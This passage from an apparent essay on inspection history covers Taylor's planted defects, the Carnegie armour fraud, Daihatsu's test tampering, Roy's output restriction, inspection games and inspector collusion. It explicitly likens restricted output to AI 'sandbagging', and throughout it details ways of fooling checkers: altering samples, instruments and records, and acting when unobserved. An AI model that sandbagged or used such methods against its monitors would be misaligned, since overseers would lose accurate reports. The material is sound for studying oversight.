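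Inspectors often disagreed about what to reject. Embrey reports a 1942 case in which some fabric inspectors rejected 53 per cent of the fabric while others in the same group rejected 13 per cent. Nobody had told some of them that the specification allowed a tolerance of three millimetres. In another case, two groups of inspectors disagreed about how many products in a batch were defective because one group's microscopes could resolve finer detail, though both groups' had the same magnification. Testing the inspectors' eyesight would not have revealed either problem.

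At another firm, many customers complained about defects the inspector had never been told to look for. Many of the faults for which he rejected pieces didn't matter to them. As the complaints continued, he rejected more and more pieces for the wrong reasons.

Fear can distort the figures as well. Deming tells of a factory where an inspector reported day after day that a little under 10 per cent of the product was defective. According to a rumour, the manager would close the plant if the figure reached 10 per cent, and the inspector was protecting about 300 jobs. The inspector may have had the skill and information the job needed, but had no power over what the manager would do with an accurate figure.

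Deming could tell that something was wrong because the figures varied too little. Suppose an inspector examines 200 pieces a day and 9 per cent of the factory's output is bad. She will find 18 bad pieces on average, but by chance alone she should find more than 20, or 10 per cent, on about one day in four. If she reports no such day for weeks, somebody is probably adjusting the numbers. Deming's *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) treats any inspection result as the product of a chain of operations, so a change in the inspector or the conditions can change the result even when the work is the same.

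### Checking a sample

Checking every piece is expensive, even when the test doesn't destroy it. In the first half of the twentieth century, engineers worked out how much a buyer could learn from a sample. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories published the standard tables. Their *Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) measure quality by the *fraction defective*, the number of pieces that fail a requirement divided by the total. If 10 lamps out of 1,000 are too dim, the fraction defective is 1 per cent.

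A simple plan is to draw 50 pieces at random from each large delivery, or *lot*, and accept the lot only if all 50 are good. When 1 per cent of the lot is bad, each piece drawn has a 99 per cent chance of being good, so the chance of accepting the lot is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 61 per cent. When 5 per cent is bad, the chance is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8 per cent.

The buyer therefore catches most of the worse lots by looking at very few pieces. But three times out of five she accepts a lot in which 1 per cent of the pieces are bad, which means 100 bad pieces in a lot of 10,000. To catch such lots as reliably as the 5 per cent ones, she would have to draw about 255 pieces. For lots with one bad piece in 1,000, she would need more than 2,500.

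Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors would check every piece of a rejected lot and remove the bad ones. As a result, a better supplier can leave the buyer with more bad pieces. When lots arrive 5 per cent bad, nearly all of them are rejected and cleaned up, and on average only about 0.4 per cent of the pieces the buyer receives are bad. When lots arrive 2 per cent bad, more of them pass without a full check, and the average rises to about 0.7 per cent. That is close to the highest average this plan allows, however bad the supplier is.

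All of this assumes that the inspector makes no mistakes. Suppose she judges the sample perfectly but finds only 80 per cent of the bad pieces when she cleans up a rejected lot. If the supplier's lots are 5 per cent bad, about 1.3 per cent of the pieces the buyer ends up with will be bad, rather than 0.4 per cent. False rejects do more damage, because a single one in the sample is enough to reject the whole lot. An inspector who wrongly rejects 4 per cent of good pieces would reject a lot with no bad pieces in it 87 per cent of the time. A buyer using this plan would need a more reliable check of each rejected piece before sending the lot back.

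Statisticians learned to correct sampling plans for inspector error. But *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* points out that they usually assumed a constant error rate, whereas many studies show that the rate changes with the quality of the incoming work and the complexity of each item. A correction that works for a poor supplier may therefore be wrong once the supplier improves.

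### Taylor's bicycle balls

Taylor, the founder of scientific management, faced these problems at the largest American factory making steel balls for bicycle bearings. About 120 young women inspected the balls, and Taylor called most of them "old hands" in *Shop Management* (1911). Each woman laid a row of balls in the crease between two fingers on the back of her left hand, rolled them over and over in a strong light, and used a magnet to pick out any that were dented, scratched, soft or cracked by heat. An untrained eye could not see most of these defects, so a manager could not tell from a handful of finished balls whether an inspector had done her job.

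Taylor wanted the inspectors to work faster and planned to pay them partly by quantity, which would tempt them to look less carefully. So before trying to speed up the work, he set out to make careless inspection detectable.

*The Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) describes how a factory checked its inspectors' work. Each day, four of the most trustworthy women re-examined lots that other inspectors had finished the day before. The foreman changed the number on each lot so that these "over-inspectors" did not know whose work they were checking and could not favour a friend or punish an enemy. The next day a chief inspector, chosen for her accuracy and integrity, examined one of the lots the over-inspectors had checked.

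Nobody was checking the chief inspector, though, and the inspectors at every level might still have been missing the same defects. So every two or three days the foreman secretly made up a special lot. He counted out perfect balls, added a recorded number of defective ones of each kind, and sent the lot through with the rest. Neither the inspectors nor the over-inspectors could tell it from ordinary work.

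This was a *planted-defect test*. The foreman could measure how well the inspectors worked, even if he could not do the work himself, by comparing the number of bad balls they found with the number he had put in. Because somebody first had to find those bad balls, the test covered only the kinds of defect that people at the factory already knew how to find. Inspectors who skimped could no longer count on going unnoticed, though Taylor's claim that these checks removed "all temptation" to slight the work is too strong.

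The foreman kept a daily record of how much each woman inspected and how well. Taylor raised the pay of those who did a lot of good work, cut the pay of those who fell short, and dismissed the ones he considered hopelessly slow or careless. Later the women went onto a piece rate that rose with output and still more with accuracy, as judged from the over-inspectors' findings. Taylor also shortened the working day from ten and a half hours to eight and a half, introduced four ten-minute breaks, and seated the women too far apart to talk comfortably.

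He claimed that 35 women now did the work of 120, with two-thirds greater accuracy, and earned 80 to 100 per cent more. Because they also worked shorter days, each woman's hourly output must have more than quadrupled.

Taylor's accuracy figure is hard to interpret. If accuracy means the share of bad balls that the inspectors caught, it cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it could have improved by two-thirds only if they had been catching 60 per cent or less before. That would be poor for experienced inspectors, though not much worse than the 63 per cent in the 1957 study of ball bearings. Taylor may have meant something else by accuracy. He does not say how he measured it under the old system, before there were any over-inspectors.

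Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that over-inspection and planted defects caused the improvement, because Taylor changed many other things too. He gave most of the credit to replacing women of slow perception with quicker ones, which meant laying off many of the most intelligent, hardest-working and most trustworthy inspectors.

Later research gives reason to doubt that explanation. The psychologist Ann Speed's team studied more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners to see whether tests of visual search, spatial reasoning, intelligence and eyesight predicted their accuracy. See and colleagues report that no test or group of tests explained more than 4 per cent of the variation. Finding a weapon in an X-ray image is a different skill from finding a scratch on a ball, so Taylor may still have been right about his own factory. But his accounts were not always reliable. In 1974 the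 historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared his most famous story, about a labourer loading pig iron, with the surviving evidence and concluded that much of it was fiction.

Taylor does report one failure of his own. Before shortening the day, he had the foreman interview the better and more influential inspectors one by one. After two weeks, the foreman reported that every woman he had talked to approved of working ten hours for the same pay. But when Taylor put the plan to a vote, the women voted unanimously to keep the ten and a half hours. The foreman could check whether the women were telling the truth about the balls, but not whether they were telling him what they really thought of the plan.

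## How did skilled producers get bad work past inspectors?

In 1893 a lawyer called on Henry Clay Frick, the chairman of the Carnegie Steel Company, on behalf of four of its workers. They wanted to sell evidence that the company was cheating the US Navy on armour plate. Frick sent him away, so the lawyer took the offer to the government. This account comes from American Heritage's *The Armor-plate Scandal* (2025), which openly takes the company's side.

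The Navy was building its first modern battleships, and only two American firms, Carnegie and Bethlehem Iron, could make the armour. Carnegie made its plates at Homestead, near Pittsburgh, where the company had just defeated a long and violent strike. *Early Years to Homestead* (2007) describes the works in October 1892, when Charles Schwab took over as general superintendent. At most about one in ten of the workers had been there before the strike, and Schwab told Frick the men seemed "completely worked out".

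The Navy kept inspectors at the mill who could refuse a plate, but their main difficulty was knowing how each plate had been treated. The strength of steel depends heavily on how the mill heats and cools it, and a finished plate does not show this. The 1893 contract required the company to anneal each plate (heat it and cool it slowly), temper it in oil, and anneal it again. Since the inspectors could not watch every plate at every stage, the company also had to tell them in writing exactly what it had done.

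The House Committee on Naval Affairs investigated in 1894, and its *Violation of Armor Contracts* contains testimony from eighteen days of hearings between May and August. The committee brought eleven charges. Carnegie Steel's employees substantially admitted the charges, according to *Investigation of Carnegie Steel Company by House Naval Affairs Committee*, a memorandum for a later congressional inquiry. Senator Benjamin Tillman of South Carolina had the full list of charges read in the Senate in 1897, and The Press and Banner printed it in *Tillman's Plain Talk*.

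### Changing the sample

Firing at a plate ruined it, so the Navy's inspectors chose one plate to represent a large group and sent it to the proving ground at Indian Head, Maryland. If that plate withstood the shots, the Navy accepted the whole group.

The committee found that in at least three cases the company secretly gave the plate chosen for testing extra treatment before shipping it. In one of these cases, it seemed almost certain that someone had also replaced the top half of the plate with the bottom of another. Steel from the bottom of a casting usually has fewer cavities. That plate was the test sample for 348 tons of armour worth about $180,000. *Senator's Argument for Government Armor Plant* (1916), a newspaper report of a later speech by Tillman, gives the total for the three groups of armour as 779 tons, worth more than $410,000. The company was also trying to earn a premium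 of $30 a ton on the three groups, which the Navy paid if the chosen plate passed a harsher test than the contract required.

Choosing the plates themselves didn't help the inspectors, because the plates then stayed with the company. Sampling calculations hold only if nobody improves the sample after the inspector has drawn it. Under the fifty-piece plan in the previous section, a lot with 5 per cent bad pieces has about an 8 per cent chance of acceptance. If the supplier replaces the bad pieces in the sample before the buyer looks at them, the chance rises to 100 per cent.

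The company tampered with smaller samples too. To find a plate's *tensile strength*, a tester cuts a small bar from it, pulls the bar until it breaks, and divides the force by the area of the bar's cross-section. Employees swapped some of the inspectors' bars for bars from other plates, secretly re-treated others, and stretched some before the official test.

Stretching a bar before the test raises its measured strength because it makes the bar thinner. Suppose a bar with a cross-section of one square inch breaks at 80,000 pounds. If someone has already stretched it until the cross-section is 5 per cent smaller, it will still break at roughly 80,000 pounds, but the inspector will divide by 0.95 square inches and get about 84,200 pounds per square inch. But stretching uses up some of the steel's ability to stretch further, which the inspectors measured too. This may be why the committee also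 found employees "juggling" the measurements to make specimens look more ductile than they were.

### Changing the instrument

The superintendent of the armour-plate mill repeatedly ordered his men to manipulate the testing machine to give higher readings, and they followed his instructions.

The company also gave an inspector false gauges for checking bolts. An inspector who uses a gauge depends on whoever supplied it, which is why Gribeauval's followers had wanted a single arsenal to make all their rings. An inspector is much harder to fool with a false gauge if he brings his own or keeps a piece of known size to test gauges on.

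### Changing the record, and choosing the moment

Many of the deceptions required no metalwork. The company systematically gave inspectors false reports of how it had treated the plates. Its contracts required two treatments for every bolt, and the company reported two, but no bolt received both. Someone had also copied or stolen the inspector's stamp, which presumably let the company mark pieces he had never seen.

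Other deceptions depended on the inspector's absence. Steel shrinks as it cools, which can leave cavities inside a plate. The contract did not allow cavities, so employees plugged them, which would have left a smooth surface for inspectors to see. According to American Heritage, Schwab had this done while the government's inspectors were absent.

### The informers and the fine

The government promised the four workers a quarter of any fine that resulted from their evidence. A naval board then investigated, using only that evidence. Frick first heard of the investigation when the Navy summoned him to Washington to tell him the result. The Navy wanted to fine the company 15 per cent of the contract's value. Frick and Andrew Carnegie appealed to President Grover Cleveland, who reduced the fine to 10 per cent, or $140,484.94.

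A quarter of that is about $35,000, or nearly $8,800 each if the four men shared it equally. Some Homestead men had earned four dollars a day before the strike and about half that afterwards. Even at the old wage, one of these workers would have needed seven years to earn as much as each of the four received.

The informers therefore stood to gain a lot of money by accusing the company, and may also have held a grudge from the strike. American Heritage calls the naval board's inquiry a "starchamber proceeding", a description that seems fair. The criticism applies less to the House committee, which questioned the company's own superintendents.

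It is less clear who was responsible. According to the Ann Arbor Register's *Cut Down By Cleveland*, the president's decision in effect convicted the workmen, who had deceived even Frick. The House committee left open whether the company had known, but it did not treat the matter as a workers' prank. It held that the company's "servants" had acted to increase their gains and that the natural consequence in wartime would be "the sacrifice of the lives of our seamen".

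### Was the armour any good?

Carnegie had not yet made any armour plate when he stopped building his armour mill over the Navy's inspection rules. The Navy insisted on placing inspectors at every stage and on rigid limits for properties that steelmakers could not fully control. Carnegie thought that only resistance to gunfire mattered, so the Navy should judge armour solely by shooting at it. He resumed work after President Benjamin Harrison personally asked him to.

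Schwab testified that first-class armour inevitably contained some cavities, and that the mill could easily prevent them by adding silicon, but this would weaken the whole plate. The German firm Krupp, one of the world's leading armour makers, had shown its best plates at the Chicago exposition of 1893, and they were full of holes. If Schwab was right, the Navy's specification would have made its ships less safe, and by plugging the holes the company was giving the Navy better armour than it had asked for.

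The defence also had an argument against the fine. According to American Heritage, only three of the plates delivered by then had fallen below specification, and the Navy had rejected those. Most of the rest were 5 per cent better than the contract required, and a few were 20 per cent better. The Navy's case for the fine was poor. It reasoned that all the plates should have been 20 per cent better because some were.

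The company therefore had a good case about the cavities. The Navy could have dropped that requirement, much as Springfield's inspectors later ignored limits that did not affect how a rifle worked. However, the committee replied that the holes had reduced some plates' resistance and were shrinkage cavities, not the harmless "blowholes" the company called them.

The secret re-treatment is much harder to defend. If gunfire was the right test, the company had no good reason to prepare plates specially for it. A specially treated plate's survival is weak evidence about the untreated plates that went onto the ships. It is also hard to know which of the favourable figures to trust, because the company had tampered with both the firing tests and the tensile tests. The company could have told the Navy about the cavities and asked it to change the contract. It may have been afraid to, since it had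 no other customer for armour. But by hiding the cavities, it kept the Navy from seeing the evidence that the requirement was wrong.

Carnegie was still pressing the point in December 1894, when he wanted Congress to rule out fines for any armour that had passed the government's acceptance test. Under that rule, a company that passed by rigging the test could never have been fined for the armour. Six days later he asked Senator Matthew Quay to protect the company as long as its armour met the Navy's specifications. This was a different standard, and according to the committee, the company had not met it.

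To settle the argument, the House committee proposed taking plates off the *Monadnock*, the *Terror*, the *Oregon*, the *Indiana* and the *Massachusetts* and firing at them exactly as the Navy had fired at the samples. It also wanted to examine a 13-inch plate on the *Monterey* for a suspected cavity four feet long and, if the cavity was there, to have the gunners aim their first shot at it. The House passed the resolution, but the Senate never acted on it.

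### Steel plate and cable in wartime

Fifty years later, in March 1943, a Senate committee under Harry Truman released statements by employees of the same company's successor, the Carnegie-Illinois Steel Corporation. The Grey River Argus' *U.S. Steel Tests* (1943) reported that the employees had faked the tensile strengths and chemical analyses of steel plates for the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the Lend-Lease programme, which supplied America's allies.

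Carnegie-Illinois's president, J. Lester Perry, testified that higher management had not been involved. His only explanation was that a few individuals had honestly believed the plates would meet all requirements, and had grown lax under the pressure of wartime production. According to the memorandum on the 1894 case, probably written for Truman's committee, the company was making substantially the same defence as before. In 1894, too, the superintendents had admitted the deceptions but maintained that every plate the government had paid for met specification.

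Perry's explanation is quite believable but not very reassuring. A tester who writes down the strength he expects is close to flinching, and he may be right about nearly every plate, but the test is meant to find the plates he is wrong about. Writing false figures is also much easier than stretching bars, and it leaves no trace in the steel that a later inspector might notice.

An earlier deception, by Anaconda Wire and Cable, came to light after the goods were delivered. Defense Media Network's *Senator Harry S Truman and the Truman Committee* reports that the company sold the government $6 million worth of defective wire and cable. Half of what it sent to the Soviet Union under Lend-Lease was defective, and the Soviet government officially protested. In December 1942 the Justice Department indicted the company and five employees for conspiring to defraud the United States. Attorney General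 Francis Biddle called the case one of the most reprehensible of its kind his department had seen.

A sailor behind a weak armour plate cannot complain about it the way a foreign government can. Armour might never be shot at during its time on a ship, so the Navy could not rely on users to find the defects its inspectors had missed.

### Daihatsu's crash tests

Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, combined several of these methods. Japan's transport ministry certifies a new model based partly on the maker's own tests. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, Daihatsu admitted that it had altered the door linings in cars used for side-collision tests so that the linings would break more safely than those in the cars it sold. About 88,000 cars were affected.

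An outside committee appointed by Daihatsu reported in December 2023 that it had found 174 further irregularities, some decades old. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer, although in a real accident the car's sensors would have to detect the collision. Such a test can show that an airbag protects the passenger once it inflates, but not that it will inflate. In other cases, staff had put false information in the test reports.

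The committee blamed senior executives for extremely tight development schedules, though it did not find that they had ordered the misconduct. The schedules left engineers little room to fail a test and try again. Once a launch date is fixed, a failed crash test causes problems for everyone involved, and the people running the test could quietly turn a failure into a pass.

The consequences were much more serious than in the armour-plate case. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and its Japanese factories stood idle from late December until February. The ministry withdrew its approval of three small trucks, and Daihatsu's chairman and president both stepped down. The authorities also had the products tested again, which the US Senate had failed to do in the 1890s. Most of the cars met the safety rules. But on one model, the Cast, the doors might not unlock after a side collision, and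 Daihatsu recalled about 320,000 vehicles. The engineers who trusted their cars were therefore mostly right, but they had no way of knowing which model had a fault.

### Hiding how much one can do

Workers on a piece rate can have a reason to hide good work as well as bad. A company usually sets the rate by timing the job. If workers then earn a great deal, the company may decide it allowed too much time and cut the rate, so a fast worker can end up doing more work for the same pay.

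The sociologist Donald Roy studied this while working as a drill operator in an American machine shop. He started in 1944, stayed for about ten months, and kept a daily record of his output, which he analysed in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The company guaranteed him 85 cents an hour however little he produced. His fellow workers soon taught him never to turn in work worth more than about $1.25 an hour. One of them, Jack Starkey, explained that the company would pay a man who turned in $1.50 an hour, but only for one night, because the next day it would send people to retime the job.

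On a well-paid job, Roy worked until he reached the limit and then took it easy. On a badly paid job, he had little hope of earning much more than the 85 cents he would get anyway, so he did not try very hard. His earnings therefore fell into two clusters. He failed to reach the base rate in about half of his piecework hours, and many of the others were bunched around $1.25, with almost nothing above.

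Flinching leaves the same kind of trace in an inspector's measurements. A manager who had never used a drill could have seen the ceiling by plotting the earnings, but he could not have learned from the chart how much the men could produce without that ceiling.

Timing the jobs more carefully was not an easy solution, because the time-study man had to watch someone work, and that person could slow down. Starkey advised adding movements during the timing that the operator would leave out later. The time-study man had a stopwatch and the authority to set the price, but he had less craft skill than the operator, so he could not easily tell which movements the job needed. Frederick Taylor knew about such slowdowns and blamed them largely on employers who cut rates. The AI equivalent is a model that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

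Roy's fellow workers misled the company about how much an hour's work could produce, which was what it most needed to know to set a fair rate. They were not passing off defective parts, though, and their reasons were better than most of the others in this section.

### When does skimping pay?

Suppose a worker saves $10 by skimping on a piece, and has to pay $100 if the inspector catches him. If money is all he cares about, he will do the work properly when

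checking rate × detection rate × penalty > gain.

The checking rate is the share of pieces the inspector examines, and the detection rate is her chance of noticing skimped work in a piece she examines. If skimping gains the worker $10 and the penalty is $100, his chance of getting caught must be above 10 per cent to deter him. An inspector who notices half of the skimped pieces she examines must therefore check more than 20 per cent of all pieces. If she notices only 10 per cent, no checking rate will deter him, because even checking every piece gives an expected penalty of $10, which only equals his gain.

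This assumes he keeps the $10 even if she catches him. If he loses the $10 too, she needs to check about 18 per cent of pieces in the first case and 91 per cent in the second.

An inspector's detection rate can fall as bad pieces become rarer. The inspector in the previous section's example caught 80 per cent of bad pieces when they were common and about 25 per cent when they were rare. To deter this worker, she would have to check about 13 per cent of pieces in the first situation and 40 per cent in the second. An inspector who deters skimping may therefore become worse at detecting it, and need to check more often when there seems to be less reason to.

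False rejects also weaken deterrence, because they punish workers who have done nothing wrong. Deterrence depends on how much skimping *increases* a worker's chance of a penalty. The nuclear weapons inspectors rejected 85 per cent of bad parts and 35 per cent of good ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. They would deter skimping no better than inspectors who caught half the bad parts and never rejected a good one.

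### Why not use enormous penalties?

The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that the cheapest way to deter crime is to combine a tiny chance of detection with a huge punishment, because checking costs money and a threat costs very little. With a penalty of $10,000 in the example above, even the inspector who notices only 10 per cent of skimped pieces could deter the worker by checking slightly more than one piece in a hundred.

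*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) models a worker who hands over a deposit when he starts and loses it if the firm catches him shirking. Even a firm that spends nothing on monitoring will notice some shirking by chance. If it would notice 2 per cent of the time, and shirking is worth $10 to the worker, a $500 deposit is enough to deter him, and the firm need not hire any inspectors.

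In practice, firms monitor their workers heavily. In 1983 about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Firms typically looked at every expense claim, although they could have checked one in a thousand and ruined anyone they caught cheating.

Dickens and his co-authors considered several explanations for why firms rarely ask workers for deposits. Lack of money doesn't fully explain it, because firms rarely ask even for what workers could afford. A firm might also falsely accuse workers to keep their deposits. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would not solve this, because the employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to get longer hours or lower pay. Dickens and his co-authors thought the most likely reasons were that the law restricts such penalties and that harsh punishments damage morale.

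They gave little weight to honest mistakes by the firm, arguing that it could reserve large penalties for cases where it was certain. That may work for theft, but it is less convincing for factory inspection, where a bad piece can result from bad material or a worn tool, and where the inspector is often wrong about whether the piece is bad.

The Navy's fine was moderate. The company stood to lose 10 per cent of the value of its armour if someone exposed it. If it had put the chance of exposure at one in two, the expected fine would have been 5 per cent, less than the $30 premium alone, which was worth nearly 6 per cent of the price on the three groups with re-treated plates. The whole fine was also smaller than the $180,000 value of the largest group whose acceptance is known to have depended on a re-treated plate, though the company could presumably have salvaged something from a rejected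 group.

The Navy's promise to the informers may have mattered more than the size of the fine. The inspectors at the mill were unlikely to discover the fraud, but the workers who carried it out already knew about it. Rewarding informers raises the detection rate even if no one gets better at inspecting steel.

### Inspection games

The deterrence condition assumes that the inspector's checking rate is fixed, but inspectors also respond to what workers do. If everyone does honest work, checking seems like a waste of money, so the inspector checks less. Workers then have a reason to skimp, which gives the inspector a reason to check more. Mathematicians began studying such *inspection games* in the 1960s, mainly to work out how to verify arms-control treaties, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir surveyed the results in *Inspection Games* (2002).

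In the simplest version of the game, neither side can settle on always doing the same thing. Suppose a check costs $1, a bad piece costs the buyer $40 unless the inspector catches it, and she notices half of the bad pieces she examines. Checking a skimped piece then saves $20 on average, so checking is worth its cost only if more than 5 per cent of pieces are skimped. As before, the worker is deterred only if she checks more than 20 per cent of pieces. The equilibrium is 5 per cent skimping and 20 per cent checking, because neither side can then do better by changing.

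A larger penalty may therefore not reduce skimping at all. If the penalty rises from $100 to $200, the inspector needs to check only 10 per cent of pieces to keep the worker indifferent between skimping and working properly. The skimping rate stays at 5 per cent because it depends on the inspector's costs, not the worker's. Better detection does reduce skimping. If the inspector noticed every bad piece she examined, the rate would fall to 2.5 per cent.

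The inspector can lower the buyer's costs by committing in advance to a rate of checking. If she announces that she will check 21 per cent of pieces at random, and the worker believes her, he has no reason to skimp. This costs the buyer 21 cents a piece, compared with $2 a piece in the game without a commitment. She has to keep checking even after months of finding nothing wrong, when any manager who looks at the budget will question the expense. Taylor's daily routine of over-inspection was this sort of commitment, because the foreman did not decide each morning whether it was worth doing.

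The checks also have to be unpredictable. The company at Homestead knew which plates the Navy would shoot at and when the Navy's inspectors were away, so it could save its best work for those plates and do its plugging only while the inspectors were gone. Even a high overall rate of checking does little to deter someone who knows when no check will come.

All of these calculations also assume that an inspector who finds bad work will report it.

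## Why did inspectors side with the people they checked?

At an American aircraft plant in the early 1950s, a worker could be fired for owning a tap, a hard steel screw that cuts a new thread inside a nut. At least half of the wing assemblers who had any use for a tap owned one, and a well-equipped senior mechanic had four or five. The plant's inspectors knew this and mostly allowed it. In *Crime and Punishment in the Factory*, Bensman and Gerver (1963) tried to explain how people could break such a serious rule so routinely. Bensman had spent a year as an assembler on the wing line.

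This was *collusion*, though nobody at the plant needed to pay a bribe. Collusion is an understanding, spoken or not, that an inspector will let the inspected party's faults pass.

### What the tap did

To fasten a plate to the wing, an assembler pushed a bolt through a hole in the plate and screwed it into a nut that an earlier crew had fixed inside. Often the hole and the nut did not line up, which could happen even if nobody had made a mistake. Suppose the position of the nut depends on five earlier steps, each of which is allowed to be off by up to 0.2 millimetres. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the nut is one millimetre out of place, even though an inspector was right to pass every step.

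The assembler then had three choices. He could force the bolt, which might bend the plate. He could ask the engineers to authorize a repair, which usually took one to three days. Or he could run a tap through the nut at a slight angle and insert the bolt a minute later.

The plant had good reasons to forbid tapping, which means cutting a new thread in a nut. Aircraft nuts grip their bolts so that vibration cannot shake them loose, and tapping destroys that grip. A bolt in a tapped nut could work its way out in flight. Tapping also hid the misalignment, so mechanics who later serviced the plane had no record of it.

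A new worker usually learned about taps when he could not get a bolt in. His more experienced partner would try every permitted method first, then tap the nut himself and warn the newcomer never to break a tap off in the hole, where someone would find it. After some weeks, the newcomer could use a tap under supervision. Foremen, who had planes to get out, taught their crews to tap only as a last resort and out of sight. Inspectors also taught workers to be discreet. A man who used a tap in front of an inspector forced him to either enforce the rule or openly ignore it, so a considerate worker waited until the inspector left. If an inspector caught someone, a scolding from the foreman usually settled the matter.

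The Air Force, which was buying the planes, also had inspectors at the plant, and workers hid their taps more carefully from them. Occasionally, evidence of tapping led to a crackdown. Managers lectured the foremen, the foremen lectured the crews, and the plant's inspectors checked more closely. After a while everyone went back to the old arrangement. The crackdowns let managers show the Air Force that they took the rule seriously, and probably also discouraged workers from tapping when a little more effort would have lined up the holes.

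The plant's inspectors had little time, and they also lacked information because a bolt hides the thread it sits in. They worked beside the same mechanics every day and needed their cooperation. Foremen helped the workers evade inspection. Bensman could see how common tapping was, but not how many bolts later came loose.

Many sociologists at the time treated an organization as a system with goals, and thought people broke its rules either because they rejected the goals or because the rules stopped them from reaching the goals. Bensman and Gerver objected that a factory has no goals of its own to reject. The assembler wants to finish his wing and keep his job, the foreman wants his count, the inspector wants a quiet working day, and the Air Force wants a plane that holds together. They thought rules expressed how such people dealt with one another under a particular system of authority.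 A worker who tapped a nut was taking part in those dealings, not rebelling against aircraft production.

A weakness of this explanation is that it allows for so many different goals that it can be made to fit almost any behaviour. But it does predict that enforcement should change when a powerful party starts asking for something different, even if the workers and the rule stay the same, and the crackdowns fit that prediction quite well. It also implies that telling inspectors to be loyal to the company would have achieved little, because the company wanted both the rule followed and the planes built.

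### Rules that nobody enforces

Alvin Gouldner, a sociologist who studied an American gypsum plant around 1950, found a milder case. The plant had a no-smoking rule because its insurers wanted one, but workers and managers ignored it. When the insurers' fire inspector was due, managers warned people, and they stopped smoking until he left.

Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* called this *mock bureaucracy*, in which managers do not enforce a rule and workers do not obey it. In his "representative" pattern, managers enforce the rules and workers obey them. In his "punishment-centered" pattern, managers try to enforce the rules and workers resist. The tap rule was mock bureaucracy for most of the year and was closer to the punishment-centered pattern during a crackdown.

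Both rules protected an outsider, and in both plants the people inside cooperated to manage the outsider's visits. The main difference is that a fire started by a cigarette at the gypsum plant could have hurt the smokers, who would have been in the building, whereas the aircraft workers did not fly the planes they worked on.

Inspectors in a machine shop could less easily ignore the work, because it could not start without their approval. Michael Burawoy worked as a machine operator in the 1970s at the factory where Donald Roy had learned to hold back his output thirty years earlier. In *Manufacturing Consent*, Burawoy describes work there as a game that operators called "making out", which meant beating the piece rate. Before an operator could run a job, an inspector had to approve the first piece. If she refused, he had to adjust the machine and try again, which reduced his chance of earning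 a bonus. The foreman also wanted the job finished and might come over to persuade her. Once she had approved the first piece, she also had some interest in the rest of the batch being good, or at least in any defects going unnoticed.

### The engine plant at Lockland

The inspectors at the Wright Aeronautical engine plant in Lockland, Ohio, were under much more direct pressure. Wright belonged to Curtiss-Wright, the second-largest American war contractor. Wright had built the plant from scratch to make a new 14-cylinder bomber engine. *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*, a wartime training bulletin, gives the contract as 1,000 engines a month.

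The Army Air Forces gave Wright an "A" inspection rating, which made the company mainly responsible for inspecting its own engines. The Army kept only a small staff for spot checks. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945), the Army's own account, quotes testimony that Wright earned the rating while it had a highly capable chief inspector. He left soon afterwards, but Wright kept the rating.

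In January 1943 some of the Army's inspectors complained to Harry Truman's Senate committee. The committee told Wright and the Army, which spent four months finding little wrong, according to Time's *Truman v. a Giant* (1943). The committee then took 1,300 pages of testimony. It concluded that Wright had caused the government to accept defective material by falsifying tests, destroying records and forging inspection reports. It also found that the Army had transferred inspectors who refused to accept material they knew was faulty, and that others were threatened with transfer if they did not accept engines that were leaking gasoline.

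HistoryNet reports that when an Army inspector rejected something, Wright could appeal to his supervisor, to a technical adviser, or to the Army's headquarters for such matters at Wright Field, and it invariably won. The company also kept inspectors from using its precision instruments, saying they lacked the training, so they had to judge parts by eye. One inspector wrote an honest report on conditions at Lockland and was immediately banned from every Wright plant. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* quotes testimony from another inspector, who had protested about rough bearings and was told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey". It adds that some Army officials considered it "insubordination" to write to elected officials about such things.

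These inspectors therefore lacked both information and power, and the company's managers did much of the evading. According to The Cincinnati Enquirer (1944), company technicians admitted at a court-martial in April 1944 that they had falsified laboratory tests on a supervisor's orders. The court also heard that Army inspectors had passed parts they believed to be defective. An Army adviser on Wright engines admitted losing his job after company officials "wined and dined" him.

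### What the company and the Army said

The Army sent Lieutenant General William Knudsen, a former head of General Motors, to lead its own investigation. He agreed that there had been careless inspection but found no evidence that the plant had shipped many defective engines. The committee called this "wishful thinking" and pointed out that his team had arrived after the company knew about the worst complaints.

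Guy Vaughan, president of Curtiss-Wright, denied that Wright had ever sold products "known to the company" to contain defective parts. Robert Patterson, Under Secretary of War, said the situation was much less sensational than the committee's report suggested. He said the Army had corrected the problems right after Knudsen's investigation, and denied that any engines "known to be defective" had gone into service. Both denials depend on the word "known", and a company can avoid knowing about a defect by keeping inspectors away from the instruments that would reveal it.

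Vaughan also asked what was wrong with three engines that inspectors had found crated and ready to ship. One lacked a wire that locked a gear in place, one had corroded cylinders, and the third had a broken gear tooth and a dead magneto, the device that makes the spark. Vaughan replied that he did not consider them defective.

Arthur Nutt, Wright's head of engineering, blamed one disgruntled Army inspector. *Lockland Investigation*, a post by sithomas (2023) on a historical society's forum, quotes a letter in which Nutt says the inspector rejected a small gear because a drop of acid had left a spot that was not on the drawing. According to Nutt, the chief Army inspector then accepted the gear "without question". He says the man who had rejected it, whom the Army later transferred for constantly causing trouble, took his grievance to Congress. Nutt had an obvious interest in this version and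 had heard part of it second-hand. His account of the gear may still be true, but one pedantic rejection cannot account for forged reports. His story is also an example of a superior overruling an inspector in the company's favour.

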